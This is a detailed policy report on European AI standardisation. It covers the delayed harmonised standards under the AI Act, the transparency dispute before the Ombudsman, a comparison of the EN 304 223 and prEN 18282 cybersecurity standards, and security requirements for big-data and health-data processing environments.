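The Commission issued the AI request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they missed that deadline too. It was hardly realistic, since the standards bodies had already told Euronews in April 2025 that the work would run into 2026. The drafts still had to go through editing, an assessment by the Commission, consultations and votes.

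Slides in a Council of the EU document give several reasons for the delay. The standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Starting early may also have caused problems. For more than a year after the first request, the experts were trying to write detailed rules for the AI Act while politicians were still changing it.

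On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee committees such as JTC 21, stopped new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the experts had dealt with the comments from the public enquiries, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later, the boards agreed on an "exceptional package of measures", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). JTC 21 was to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. A draft with a positive result in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

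Skipping the vote saves time but delays corrections. CEN and CENELEC would address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, and would start work on that version immediately after publication. If a security researcher noticed during the enquiry that a draft's test for backdoors missed a well-known kind, the first edition could still contain the faulty test, and companies might rely on it for years. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but that would cause the delay the measures were meant to prevent.

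Several key people involved in the work opposed the decision, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, the working groups would still see every draft, and the public enquiry remained open to everyone. They also argued that the decision balanced speed with inclusiveness at a time when companies urgently needed the standards.

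The measures have so far produced less than the two organisations hoped. At a meeting of JTC 21 in Copenhagen that November, the Commission again pressed for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. By 21 October 2026, three weeks into the target quarter, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of them, EN 18286, after the usual formal vote.

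### How the delay changed the law

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to its second recital, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because the standards were delayed and partly because member states were late in setting up their supervisory authorities and conformity assessment.

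Sources differ on when the regulation was adopted. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but the regulation's title gives 8 July. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) helps explain the difference, because it lists separate decisions by the Parliament on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

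*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought itself more time. This seems fair for the standards, because the new dates are fixed and providers would face the same problem in December 2027 if the standards were late again. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has some margin. EN 18286 took a year from its CEN-CENELEC enquiry draft in October 2025 to its citation. If prEN 18282 took equally long from its draft of May 2026, the Commission could cite it in about May 2027, roughly seven months before the rules apply to Annex III systems. That estimate assumes that nothing goes wrong, and it would still leave companies little time to redesign a product.

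The amendments also gave the standards bodies more work, and some of the same experts will presumably have to do it. A new paragraph in Article 40 requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These standards are meant to help companies comply with the AI Act and the EU's product-safety laws at the same time, for example when a medical device contains high-risk AI.

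The procedure has not begun for general-purpose models. The European Parliament found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Commission refers developers to its code of practice for these models, which it presents as a comparable tool, but the code gives no presumption of conformity. Developers of models with systemic risk therefore already have a cybersecurity duty, but no harmonised standard on how to meet it is being prepared.

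### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the process in July 2025. It cites the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argues that the public should therefore be able to see who writes them and how. The group wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants reveal their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working documents to the public. It also describes AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies".

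The rules of CEN and CENELEC allow little disclosure of how standards are drafted or who drafts them. Working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. Under a code of conduct, participants who use unminuted information from a meeting may not identify the other participants or their employers without those participants' consent. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed an expert.

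This secrecy makes it hard to check whether large companies dominate the committee. The European Commission has no official statistics on the experts' backgrounds, but it cites a survey that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That counts against the complaint, but "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the campaigners want to know whether it does. A count of members also does not show who wrote the text, and large companies can more easily pay someone to attend every meeting.

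The Commission defends a central role for industry on the grounds that translating legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialised knowledge, and that private companies are the main users of those specifications. The argument is particularly strong for AI security, because the companies that run large models see attacks that outsiders do not. This is a good reason to include their experts, but not to withhold from the public who employs them.

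Other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group that drafted EN 18286. ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Environmental groups mostly just follow the work. The EU helps pay for this participation, but the sums are modest. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants for its work on all standards, and AI is only a small part of that work.

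Another complaint is that companies must pay to read the finished standards. The German edition of the CEN-CENELEC quality-management standard costs at least €149.80, and a company may need several standards. In the *Public.Resource.Org* case of March 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but argues that they become part of EU law only when it cites them. On that view, people should now be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission for free. Drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain closed to the public because the Commission considers that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

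The Commission also told the campaigners that its digital department did not receive the committee's agendas and minutes or hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet five officials in the AI Office can log in to JTC 21's folders on the platform. The EU's rules on public access apply to documents that an institution holds, so the public cannot request these papers, even though officials supervising the process can read them.

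In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important questions about transparency were still open. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested ways to make the bodies' procedures more open.

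Two days later her office publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission had apparently not published a reply by early December. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. To follow them, the Commission would have to persuade two private organisations to change their rules, although it could make openness a condition of its future requests to them.

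## The two cybersecurity standards written for AI systems

European standards bodies have written two sets of security requirements specifically for AI systems: ETSI's EN 304 223 and JTC 21's draft prEN 18282. Before either existed, ENISA examined whether AI needed its own security standards.

### How far general standards reach

ENISA's March 2023 analysis, by Bezombes and colleagues, starts from general standards that many companies already use. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, the procedures an organisation uses to identify its risks, choose protective measures and check that they work. ISO/IEC 27002 describes those measures, and ISO 9001 covers quality management. The analysis found the two ISO/IEC standards relevant to confidentiality, integrity and availability. ISO 9001 helps mainly with integrity and availability, since checks on data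 quality can also catch poisoned data.

Some of the gaps were only differences in vocabulary. Software quality standards deal with "data manipulation" but do not mention poisoning, so an engineer looking for protection against poisoning might overlook a measure that already exists. Guidance on how to apply the general standards to AI could solve this.

Other gaps were harder to close. ISO/IEC 27001 applies to an organisation as a whole, but Bezombes and colleagues point out that the right security measures depend on an analysis of each system. Even if the software company in the water example had a certificate, strong passwords and well-trained staff, a small change in one sensor reading could drastically change its pressure model's output.

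Machine learning also makes ordinary software testing less effective. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, its workings are hard to inspect, and a tiny change in the input can greatly change the output. Reliable metrics would help, because users who know how often a model normally errs can treat a sudden rise in errors as a possible attack. According to the analysis, this check works better against large-scale attacks than targeted ones. An attacker who needs a valve to open only once, for example, would hardly change the average error rate.

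There was not yet much to standardise for some attacks, such as adversarial examples, because researchers were still working on defences against them and on ways to measure and certify a model's robustness to them. Bezombes and colleagues warned that this could leave gaps in the standards for Article 15 of the AI Act, particularly on adversarial examples and data poisoning. Besides the gap in traceability, they found no adequate standards on the competence of the people who assess AI systems.

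The analysis therefore supports new, more specific standards only for the model, its data and its tests, because general standards can protect the organisation and its infrastructure. prEN 18282 follows this division closely, but EN 304 223 covers both areas.

ISO and IEC are preparing their own guidance, ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them. It was at a preparatory stage in 2023 and had become a draft international standard by May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC adapted the draft's definition of data poisoning for prEN 18282.

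### EN 304 223 and its thirteen principles

EN 304 223 grew out of a voluntary code of practice from the British government, and its definition of end-users still refers to the expectations that "the voluntary Code" places on other parties. ETSI published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and put it through the approval procedure for European Standards between 8 September and 8 December. National standards bodies approved it, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. The step from specification to European Standard took only eight months, but ETSI had the easier task because it began with a finished text and did not have to satisfy a request from the Commission.

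The standard applies to AI models and systems, including generative AI. It is not designed for academics who build systems only for research and never deploy them. Its thirteen principles cover five phases of a system's life cycle.

| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers manage the risk from functions that a system does not need, such as image input in a model that only handles text |
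| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Developers and system operators publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | System operators tell users where and how they will use and store their data |
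| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor behaviour | System operators log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Anyone retiring a system securely deletes its data and configuration details |

ETSI assigns most of the work to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators build it into their own infrastructure or maintain it there, and data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. One organisation can have several roles. In the water example, the software company and the maker of the open-weight model are both developers. The utility is a system operator, and also a data custodian because it controls the sensor data.

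These roles partly overlap with those in the AI Act. A developer can be a provider under the Act, and a system operator can be a deployer, or a provider if it changes the system. The Act has no equivalent of the data custodian, which is a useful role because the person who sets permissions on a data store may work for neither the provider nor the deployer.

The standard also requires developers to tell system operators about any threat they find but cannot resolve, and requires the operators to tell end-users. The utility would therefore learn that its pressure model has a known weakness, and could plan around it.

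### What a company has to do and what it can skip

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI divides the thirteen principles into 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 are only recommendations. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements. Testing and monitoring are the main ways to notice an attack on a model, but four of the six provisions on testing and three of the four on monitoring are recommendations.

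A system operator "shall" keep logs but only "should" analyse them for anomalies and security breaches, so the utility could store logs without ever analysing them and still meet the requirement. The utility must also adapt its disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but the ability to restore a known good state is only recommended. Using independent security testers is also optional.

The main requirement on adversarial examples is that developers and system operators must ensure a system is designed and implemented to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It does not specify which attacks, how strong they may be or how many errors are acceptable. A separate recommendation on threat modelling gives data poisoning and two attacks on the confidentiality of training data as examples, but does not mention adversarial examples.

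The two standards also define adversarial attacks differently. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, but also classifies data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. Under that definition, the requirement to withstand adversarial attacks includes poisoning. The AI Act and prEN 18282 treat the two separately, so a company using both standards would have to translate between them. In ENISA's analysis, Bezombes and colleagues warned that without common terms "the first risk to cybersecurity would be not understanding each other", and their first recommendation was to agree on such terms.

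### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity

EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, because the Commission's request went only to CEN and CENELEC. ETSI lists the Act only among the standard's informative references, which a company does not need to consult to conform. Unlike prEN 18282, the standard also has no Annex ZA, which maps a harmonised standard's clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to cover.

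If the software company followed every provision, it could cite this in its technical documentation as evidence of good practice. But authorities would not have to presume that the pressure software met Article 15(5), so the company would still have to show that its measures were appropriate.

The standard requires system operators to apply controls based on considerations that include cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This provision would probably need rewriting before the standard could support the Act, because a company's risk tolerance may not reflect the danger to its customers. The Commission saw much the same problem in ISO/IEC 42001.

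EN 304 223 may still be more useful to the utility than prEN 18282. It covers the utility's own work as an operator, and the utility's contract with the software company could require the company to follow it. It also covers access controls, incident plans and other ordinary protections that prEN 18282 leaves out. According to Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, ETSI plans "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary, in work that also addresses confidentiality and copyright.

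In the same article, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee and seems to have co-written ENISA's analysis, said that organisations could have "full confidence" in the resulting systems. The standard itself, however, states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after a company has applied controls.

### How prEN 18282 works

Working Group 5 of JTC 21, for which the Danish standards body provides the secretariat, began the project in October 2024. At the time, the CEN-CENELEC project description covered AI systems in general and high-risk systems in particular. The May 2026 draft formally covers only high-risk systems, but companies can also apply it to other AI systems.

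The draft leads a provider through a sequence in which each step supplies material for the next. For the pressure software, the CEN-CENELEC sequence might look like this:

1. The company describes the relevant circumstances, including the system's purpose, its assets and how the utility will run it. Some sensors sit in street cabinets that a stranger could open. An annex on AI-specific assets is a binding part of the standard.
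2. It identifies vulnerabilities specific to AI. Tests during development might show that the model reacts strongly to small changes in two of the sensors.
3. It identifies threats that could exploit them, such as a person who opens a cabinet and alters the signal.
4. It determines which risks are relevant and which it can accept, and connects the result to the system's general risk management. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard for that, prEN 18228.
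5. It selects and implements measures against each relevant class of attack.
6. It tests them, and repeats the tests when certain events in the system's life call for it. Retraining on new sensor data would be an obvious case.
7. It documents every step, including what the utility needs to know in the instructions for use.

The order discourages a company from buying a security tool and justifying it afterwards. The draft also links vulnerabilities, threats and measures to one another, so an inspector could pick a threat from the documentation and trace what the company did about it.

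Two definitions in the CEN-CENELEC draft could cause difficulties. The AI Act requires solutions that suit "the relevant circumstances", which in ordinary language includes permanent features such as the location of the sensors. The draft defines circumstances as "situational, short-term" conditions and calls long-term conditions the "environment". Taken literally, these definitions would exclude the street cabinets from the circumstances, even though the clause on circumstances includes the system's assets and operational context.

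The other definition is of cybersecurity risk, which the draft takes from the Cyber Resilience Act and describes as potential loss or disruption. A note refers to harm "to an organization". The draft also includes the AI Act's definition of risk and mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights in its introduction, so the experts clearly meant to cover harm to people. A provider could still read the note as allowing it to count only its own losses, and the Commission's assessors may well want the note changed.

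Measures that concern the company more than the product, such as an AI management system, appear only as recommendations in an annex. This fits the Commission's preference for standards about a product's design and properties.

### The five functions, applied to adversarial examples

CEN-CENELEC gives each of the Act's five threats a separate clause for each of the five functions in Article 15(5) (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control). This makes 25 clauses, and a further clause covers generative models.

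Prevention is meant to stop an attack from working. The draft defines detection as identifying an attack or attempted attack, for example from unusual data or system behaviour. Responding is the immediate reaction, and resolving removes the cause. In prEN 18282, a control is a measure that limits the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk, whereas in ISO/IEC 27002 it is any protective measure.

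Suppose an attacker opens two street cabinets and adds a slight ripple to the readings of two pressure sensors. Each reading stays within its normal range, but together they cause the model to falsely detect a burst main and close a valve, which cuts off a district. The table illustrates each function with one possible measure for the pressure software. These measures are not quoted from the draft.

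| Function | Possible measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Train the model on readings with deliberately added disturbances, so that small changes affect it less | It may not help against disturbances unlike those in training |
| Detect | Compare each sensor with its neighbours and with what is physically possible in the pipes | An attacker who controls several neighbouring sensors can keep them consistent |
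| Respond | Ignore the suspect sensors, alert an operator and switch to fixed rules | An attacker could trigger false alarms just to put the AI out of action |
| Resolve | Secure the cabinets, add the recorded attack to the training data and test the new model | Retraining takes time and can introduce new errors |
| Control | Limit how far and how fast the software can move any valve, whatever the model's output | A genuine burst may require a faster movement |

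Detection, response and control can all work even when the ripple has caused the model to give a wrong output, which makes them especially valuable while nobody can reliably prevent adversarial examples. Bezombes and colleagues likewise suggest pairing AI with other hardware or software, such as a supervising system that deactivates a self-driving car under abnormal conditions. They add that this changes the security risks of the whole system. In the water example, an attacker who altered the valve limits would remove the last protection.

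The company would then have to test the result. The draft's requirements on adversarial testing include choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and making assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those assumptions matter for the pressure software because it started from an open-weight model. An attacker could download the original, use it to develop altered readings, and try them on the utility's version. Further training would have changed the weights, but it would be rash to assume that the attacker knew nothing about the model.

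### What the draft leaves out

prEN 18282 does not cover conventional cybersecurity. If the attacker in the adversarial example instead made every sensor report zero pressure, a program with rules written by people would react wrongly too. By the test that Nolte and colleagues propose, this is not a vulnerability specific to AI. The company would have to protect the sensors and their connections under other rules, even though the consequences for residents could be the same.

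Like the Act, the draft focuses on outsiders. CEN-CENELEC describes the draft's aim as resilience against "unauthorized third parties", so the standard would not settle whether Article 15(5) covers a company's own engineers.

Attacks on availability also receive less attention. Bezombes and colleagues describe "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model compute for much longer than usual. Such an input could delay the pressure software during a real burst. The grid follows the five threats named in the Act, none of which is an attack on availability, so it has no separate row for these attacks. The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk does include availability, so a careful provider would still consider them. EN 304 223 gives rate limits as an example of how to protect a model's interface, which would help against a flood of sponge examples but not against a single one.

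### Permission to use alternative measures

Under the third of the draft's four guiding principles, a provider can use alternative measures where specific techniques "are not reasonably attainable", but must be able to justify those measures in the technical documentation. According to the draft, this is because AI security techniques are still developing and are not equally mature or available for every type of system. The fourth principle states that no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks.

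This flexibility makes sense in some cases. A company that trains its own model can easily add disturbances to the training data, but a company that rents access to someone else's model may be unable to. Stricter checks on inputs and outputs could then be a fair substitute.

It is less clear how an alternative would affect the presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC presents the principles as rules for interpreting and applying the whole document, so a provider could argue that a justified alternative still counts as following the standard. If the Commission cited the standard in its present form, the provider might then benefit from the presumption by using a measure that the standard does not describe. Under internal control, no outside body would have to review the justification first. The Commission's criteria for harmonised standards exclude arbitrary choices, so it might require tighter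 wording, for example a test showing that the alternative works at least as well.

### The enquiry and the expected publication date

prEN 18282 entered its public enquiry on 7 May 2026. According to the CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry, this step had been due on 27 August 2025, so the draft was more than eight months late. The German part of the CEN-CENELEC enquiry closed on 15 July 2026. The standards bodies had apparently not published a result by early December. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists prEN 18282 as under development in an overview that already includes EN 18286 among the published standards.

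In June 2026 the CEN-CENELEC entry listed 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. This forecast was made before the enquiry ended, so it can't reflect the comments. If the result is positive, the draft could skip the formal vote, which would make the date more plausible.

The Commission would then have to assess the standard and cite it. For EN 18286, this took about three months from adoption on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At that pace, prEN 18282 would give a presumption of conformity from about mid-April 2027. An estimate based on the time EN 18286 took from enquiry draft to citation would be a month later. Both estimates assume that the Commission will find the cybersecurity standard as easy to accept, which is doubtful because it is much more technical.

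### Whether anyone can test compliance

The two texts differ most in whom they address and in how an assessor could check the result.

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI models and systems in general, including supporting infrastructure | AI-specific security of high-risk systems; conventional cybersecurity excluded |
| Force | Voluntary European Standard; no presumption of conformity under the AI Act | Draft without legal effect; presumption of conformity if the Commission cites the final version |
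| Addressee | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Mainly the provider of the AI system |
| Adversarial examples | One general requirement to withstand attacks | Measures for five functions, plus adversarial testing |
| Testability | Many simple checks on documents and procedures; no threshold for resisting attacks | Requirements for test design, attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria; justified alternatives allowed |

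Both standards can be criticised for requirements that are too general to test. This applies strongly to the sentence in EN 304 223 about withstanding adversarial attacks. Two assessors could follow the standard and reach opposite results, because one might alter the water sensors' readings by 1% and pass the software, while the other altered them by 5% and failed it. Other requirements in the standard are testable. Anyone can check whether a developer has an inventory of its assets, publishes a vulnerability policy or releases the cryptographic fingerprints that let customers verify a model file. ETSI has also put its method for assessing conformance in a separate specification, TS 104 216, which it can update more easily than a European Standard.

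Defenders of general wording usually argue that the techniques are immature. Bezombes and colleagues found that research results on AI security were often not comparable, so it was not always clear what worked under which conditions. A fixed threshold would therefore have little basis. It could also do harm, because companies would train their models to resist the prescribed test and might neglect other attacks. That analysis dates from March 2023, which is old for AI research, but JTC 21 expressed much the same reservation in its May 2026 draft.

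The defence is a convincing argument against setting a single number for all AI systems, because sensor readings, X-ray images and text differ too much for one to make sense. But even with immature techniques, a provider can state before a test which attacks it will use, how strong they will be, what the attacker knows and what result counts as a failure. Another team could then repeat the test and challenge the choices. EN 304 223 does not require this for adversarial attacks. prEN 18282 comes much closer because its testing requirements address each of these points.

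It is uncertain how much freedom providers will have over the acceptance criteria in the final standard. According to its scope, the CEN-CENELEC draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. If a provider could set its own pass mark, those criteria would be written down but not otherwise objective. Bezombes and colleagues expected the seriousness of the gaps to depend on how the EU organised conformity assessment. The EU chose internal control for systems such as the pressure software, so the company that chooses the test would also judge the result. An outside assessor could use experience to make up for vague wording, but under internal control the standard itself has to be more precise.

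## Security requirements for large data systems

The draft standard prEN 18282 does not cover the ordinary security of the machines that store and process training data. In the tumour example, those machines would probably form a large data system, because a shared archive of scans soon outgrows a single computer. Hadoop, a widely used open-source platform for such systems, splits files into blocks, stores copies of each block on several machines (called nodes) and has the nodes process their blocks in parallel. This makes the system fast and lets it keep working when a disk fails, but it also gives an attacker more possible ways in.

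### Why many machines are harder to secure than one

Nodes in a cluster depend on each other to process data correctly. According to the international standard ISO/IEC 20547-4, *Information technology — Big data reference architecture* (2020), the designers of platforms such as Hadoop mostly expected them to run on a trusted internal network and gave little thought to authentication or auditing. In a typical Hadoop job, programs called mappers each process one chunk of the data, and others called reducers combine the results. An intruder who controlled one mapper in the hospitals' cluster could make it discard every scan with a small tumour. *Big Data Threat Landscape and Good Practice Guide* (Damiani, Ardagna and colleagues, 2016) warns that malicious mappers are difficult to identify in large data sets.

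The main control is node authentication, which requires each machine to prove its identity cryptographically before joining the cluster or exchanging data. Some platforms have added Kerberos, a system in which a central server issues temporary proofs of identity, but ISO/IEC still rated their overall security as relatively weak in 2020. Authentication also does not reveal when an intruder has taken over a genuine node. To detect this, operators could run a sample of jobs on two nodes and compare the results.

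Keeping copies in many places increases the risk of a leak. Hadoop makes three copies of each block by default, and Damiani and colleagues point out that nodes holding the same data may have different levels of protection. If each of ten nodes had an independent 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A stolen copy is useless if it is encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key, so the hospitals would have to store the keys separately and limit who can use them. Encryption slows some platforms considerably, and it doesn't stop a faulty program from destroying all the copies at once, so the hospitals would also need a separate backup.

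Large data systems also combine data from sources that are not equally trustworthy. Source validation addresses this by checking where data came from and filtering out implausible values. *Big Data Security* (Naydenov, Liveri et al., 2015) describes a power company that could not validate the smart meters in its customers' homes. The company gave each source a confidence level and did not let data with low or medium confidence trigger actions that could affect the grid. Validation has limits, since a genuine hospital scanner can still supply a mislabelled scan, and an attacker can poison the data through a trusted source.

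When data arrives in a continuous stream, there is little time to check it, and engineers may leave out controls that slow it down. Logging lets them investigate afterwards, provided nobody has tampered with the logs. Damiani and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an attacker altered a Hadoop server's log entries before the logging service could collect them. The system appeared to work normally, but its administrators would have seen false records. Operators should therefore move logs quickly off the machine to a store that its administrators cannot edit. Logs can also become too large to keep in full, so Naydenov and colleagues suggest compressing them and searching only a short description of their contents.

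Combining data sets can reveal information that no single set reveals. A hospital archive without names may still contain a patient's age, postcode and date of treatment, and a local news report about an accident could supply the name. Large data systems make this easier because they often link records on arrival to speed up later analysis. Hospitals could limit linkage by giving each research project different pseudonyms for the same patients, restricting which data sets researchers may join, and checking results before release. However, they cannot control what an outsider already knows, and much of the value of large data sets comes from combining them.

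### ENISA's reports and what became of their advice

ENISA published both reports in December 2015 and January 2016. Damiani and colleagues sorted the threats into five groups: accidental damage or loss, interception, deliberate abuse, legal violations, and organisational problems, meaning a shortage of skilled staff. They distinguished a breach, in which someone breaks in, from a leak, which can happen without any hostile act, for example when a company reveals more than it intended to a contractor that analyses its data.

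Physical attacks and disasters were left out on the grounds that keeping multiple copies of the data greatly reduces their effects. This is reasonable for a fire, since the data remains available elsewhere, but copies don't protect confidentiality if a thief steals an unencrypted disk of patients' scans.

Many owners kept their security assessments confidential, so little evidence from real systems was available. The three cases that Naydenov and colleagues studied are therefore useful, although they are too few and too old to describe current practice. A bank encrypted data on its way to the system but not inside it. A power company and a telecoms operator did not encrypt data in either place, because their meters and base stations could not encrypt what they sent.

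The table compares the recommendations of Naydenov and colleagues with the closest later developments. ENISA's advice did not necessarily cause them.

| Recommendation in 2015 | Closest later development |
|---|---|
| Policy makers should give guidance on secure use in critical sectors | NIS2 makes risk management a legal duty in 18 sectors |
| Vendors should invest in compliance with security standards | The Cyber Resilience Act sets binding requirements for digital products |
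| Authorities should encourage vendors to build in authentication | The Cyber Resilience Act requires protection against unauthorised access |
| Standards bodies should adapt standards to big data or write new ones | ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 20547-4 in 2020 |
| Companies should train more specialists | NIS2 includes cybersecurity training, but not specifically for large data systems |

Damiani and colleagues argued that adapting ordinary security measures to larger volumes of data had produced "partial and ineffective approaches", and they called for solutions designed for big data. EU laws instead mostly apply to products, organisations and personal data, whatever the size of the data system. Many large data systems run on cloud providers' machines, and the European Commission set detailed NIS2 rules for these providers in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690.

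The general approach avoids arguments about when data becomes "big". It works well for passwords, updates and network traffic, but less well for linkage. A company could secure every machine in its cluster and still release a table that identifies patients when combined with public records. The GDPR applies in that case, but the company has to work out for itself how much linkage is safe.

### Three international standards, two of them unfinished

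ISO/IEC 20547-4 is the only one of the three relevant international standards available in final form. It adds security and privacy to a reference architecture, a general model of the roles, activities and components in a large data system. It covers governance, management and day-to-day operation, with separate guidance for single organisations and for groups that share data.

The ISO/IEC standard explains that a firewall around the network offers less protection when data and users are spread over many organisations, and that fixed roles such as "radiologist" or "analyst" become unmanageable with many users and data types. It therefore points to attribute-based access control, in which software uses facts about the user, the data and the circumstances to decide whether to allow each request. For example, the software could let a radiologist open scans from her own hospital for treatment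 but not for a research project.

The standard's instructions on governance are much vaguer. They include establishing metrics and managing risks, but do not specify which metrics to use or what level of risk is acceptable. Two hospitals could follow them and end up with very different protection. The standard also gives no presumption of conformity.

The periodic review of the standard began in July 2025, according to the online catalogue iTeh Standards. ISO now lists the review as closed but does not state whether it will confirm, revise or withdraw the text. The 2020 edition is still on sale for 204 Swiss francs.

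ISO/IEC 27045, on managing the risks of big data, has taken much longer. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27045*, a page by a consultancy that follows these standards, dates the original proposal to 2017. ISO and IEC abandoned a version of the project in October 2023 and registered a new one in July 2024, according to the catalogue Genorma. National bodies had until 24 February 2026 to vote on the first full draft. A second draft followed, which at this stage usually means the first needed substantial changes. The German standards body DIN accepted comments on it until 6 August, and the final standard had apparently not appeared by early December.

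The standard's first draft listed threats and controls for each of seven characteristics of big data, including volume, speed and variety. The scope published by the British standards body BSI explicitly includes big data used to design and build AI systems, but ISO's shorter summary of the second draft does not mention AI. If the final text keeps the reference to AI, the standard could help companies that have to protect an archive of training data as well as the model.

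ISO/IEC 27046 was meant to explain how to put this guidance into practice, from collecting data to destroying it. Work began in 2019 but stopped in 2023 when the 27045 project restarted, and 27046 went back to the preliminary stage. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27046* suggests 2028 as a possible publication date and questions what the standard would add to ISO/IEC 20547-4. An earlier draft, for example, included an instruction to check the integrity of transmitted data but didn't explain why or how.

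### Secure processing environments for health data

EU law is much more specific about health data. Regulation (EU) 2025/327 created the European Health Data Space, which covers the use of records in a patient's care and their secondary use for purposes such as research, innovation and policy-making. Each member state must have at least one health data access body to decide on applications for secondary use. Successful applicants work on the records in a secure processing environment, a closed workspace that its operator controls, and do not receive a copy.

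The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 defines a secure processing environment as a physical or virtual environment, together with organisational measures, in which the operator can "determine and supervise all data processing actions". These actions include displaying, storing, downloading and exporting data, and calculating new data from it. Article 73 of the European Health Data Space Regulation adds requirements on access control, auditing, controlled outputs and continuous security monitoring.

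*D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) translates these duties into more practical requirements. It was written for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps member states prepare. Operators must encrypt or otherwise protect data in storage and in transit, isolate each project from other projects and the open internet, and log every user's access and every data transfer. The specification also recommends that system administrators not see the data, but does not require this because users may need their help in exceptional cases.

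TEHDAS2 notes that outside organisations can provide the environments for access bodies as a service, so a cloud company could host one.

### Who may enter and what may leave

Suppose a university team wants to train a tumour detector on scans from hospitals in three countries. Under the rules adopted by the European Union, the process would run as follows:

1. The team submits a single application. It names everyone who would see the data, and describes the purpose, the safeguards and the computing resources required.
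2. The application goes automatically to the access bodies in all three countries. Each decides on the data within its remit, normally within three months, but may take another body's decision into account.
3. The access bodies provide anonymised data if that is enough for the purpose. If the team shows that it is not, they provide pseudonymised data, and only an access body or a trusted third party keeps the information needed to reverse the pseudonyms.
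4. The permit names the people who may enter the environment and lists the tools available to them. It lasts for up to ten years, with one possible extension of up to another ten.
5. The data in the environment must be gone within six months of the permit's expiry.

These rules also limit how data sets can be linked. A team that wants to add its own data set must describe it in the application, so the access body can consider what the combined data might reveal. Applicants who need only a statistic can have the access body calculate it, in which case they never see the underlying records.

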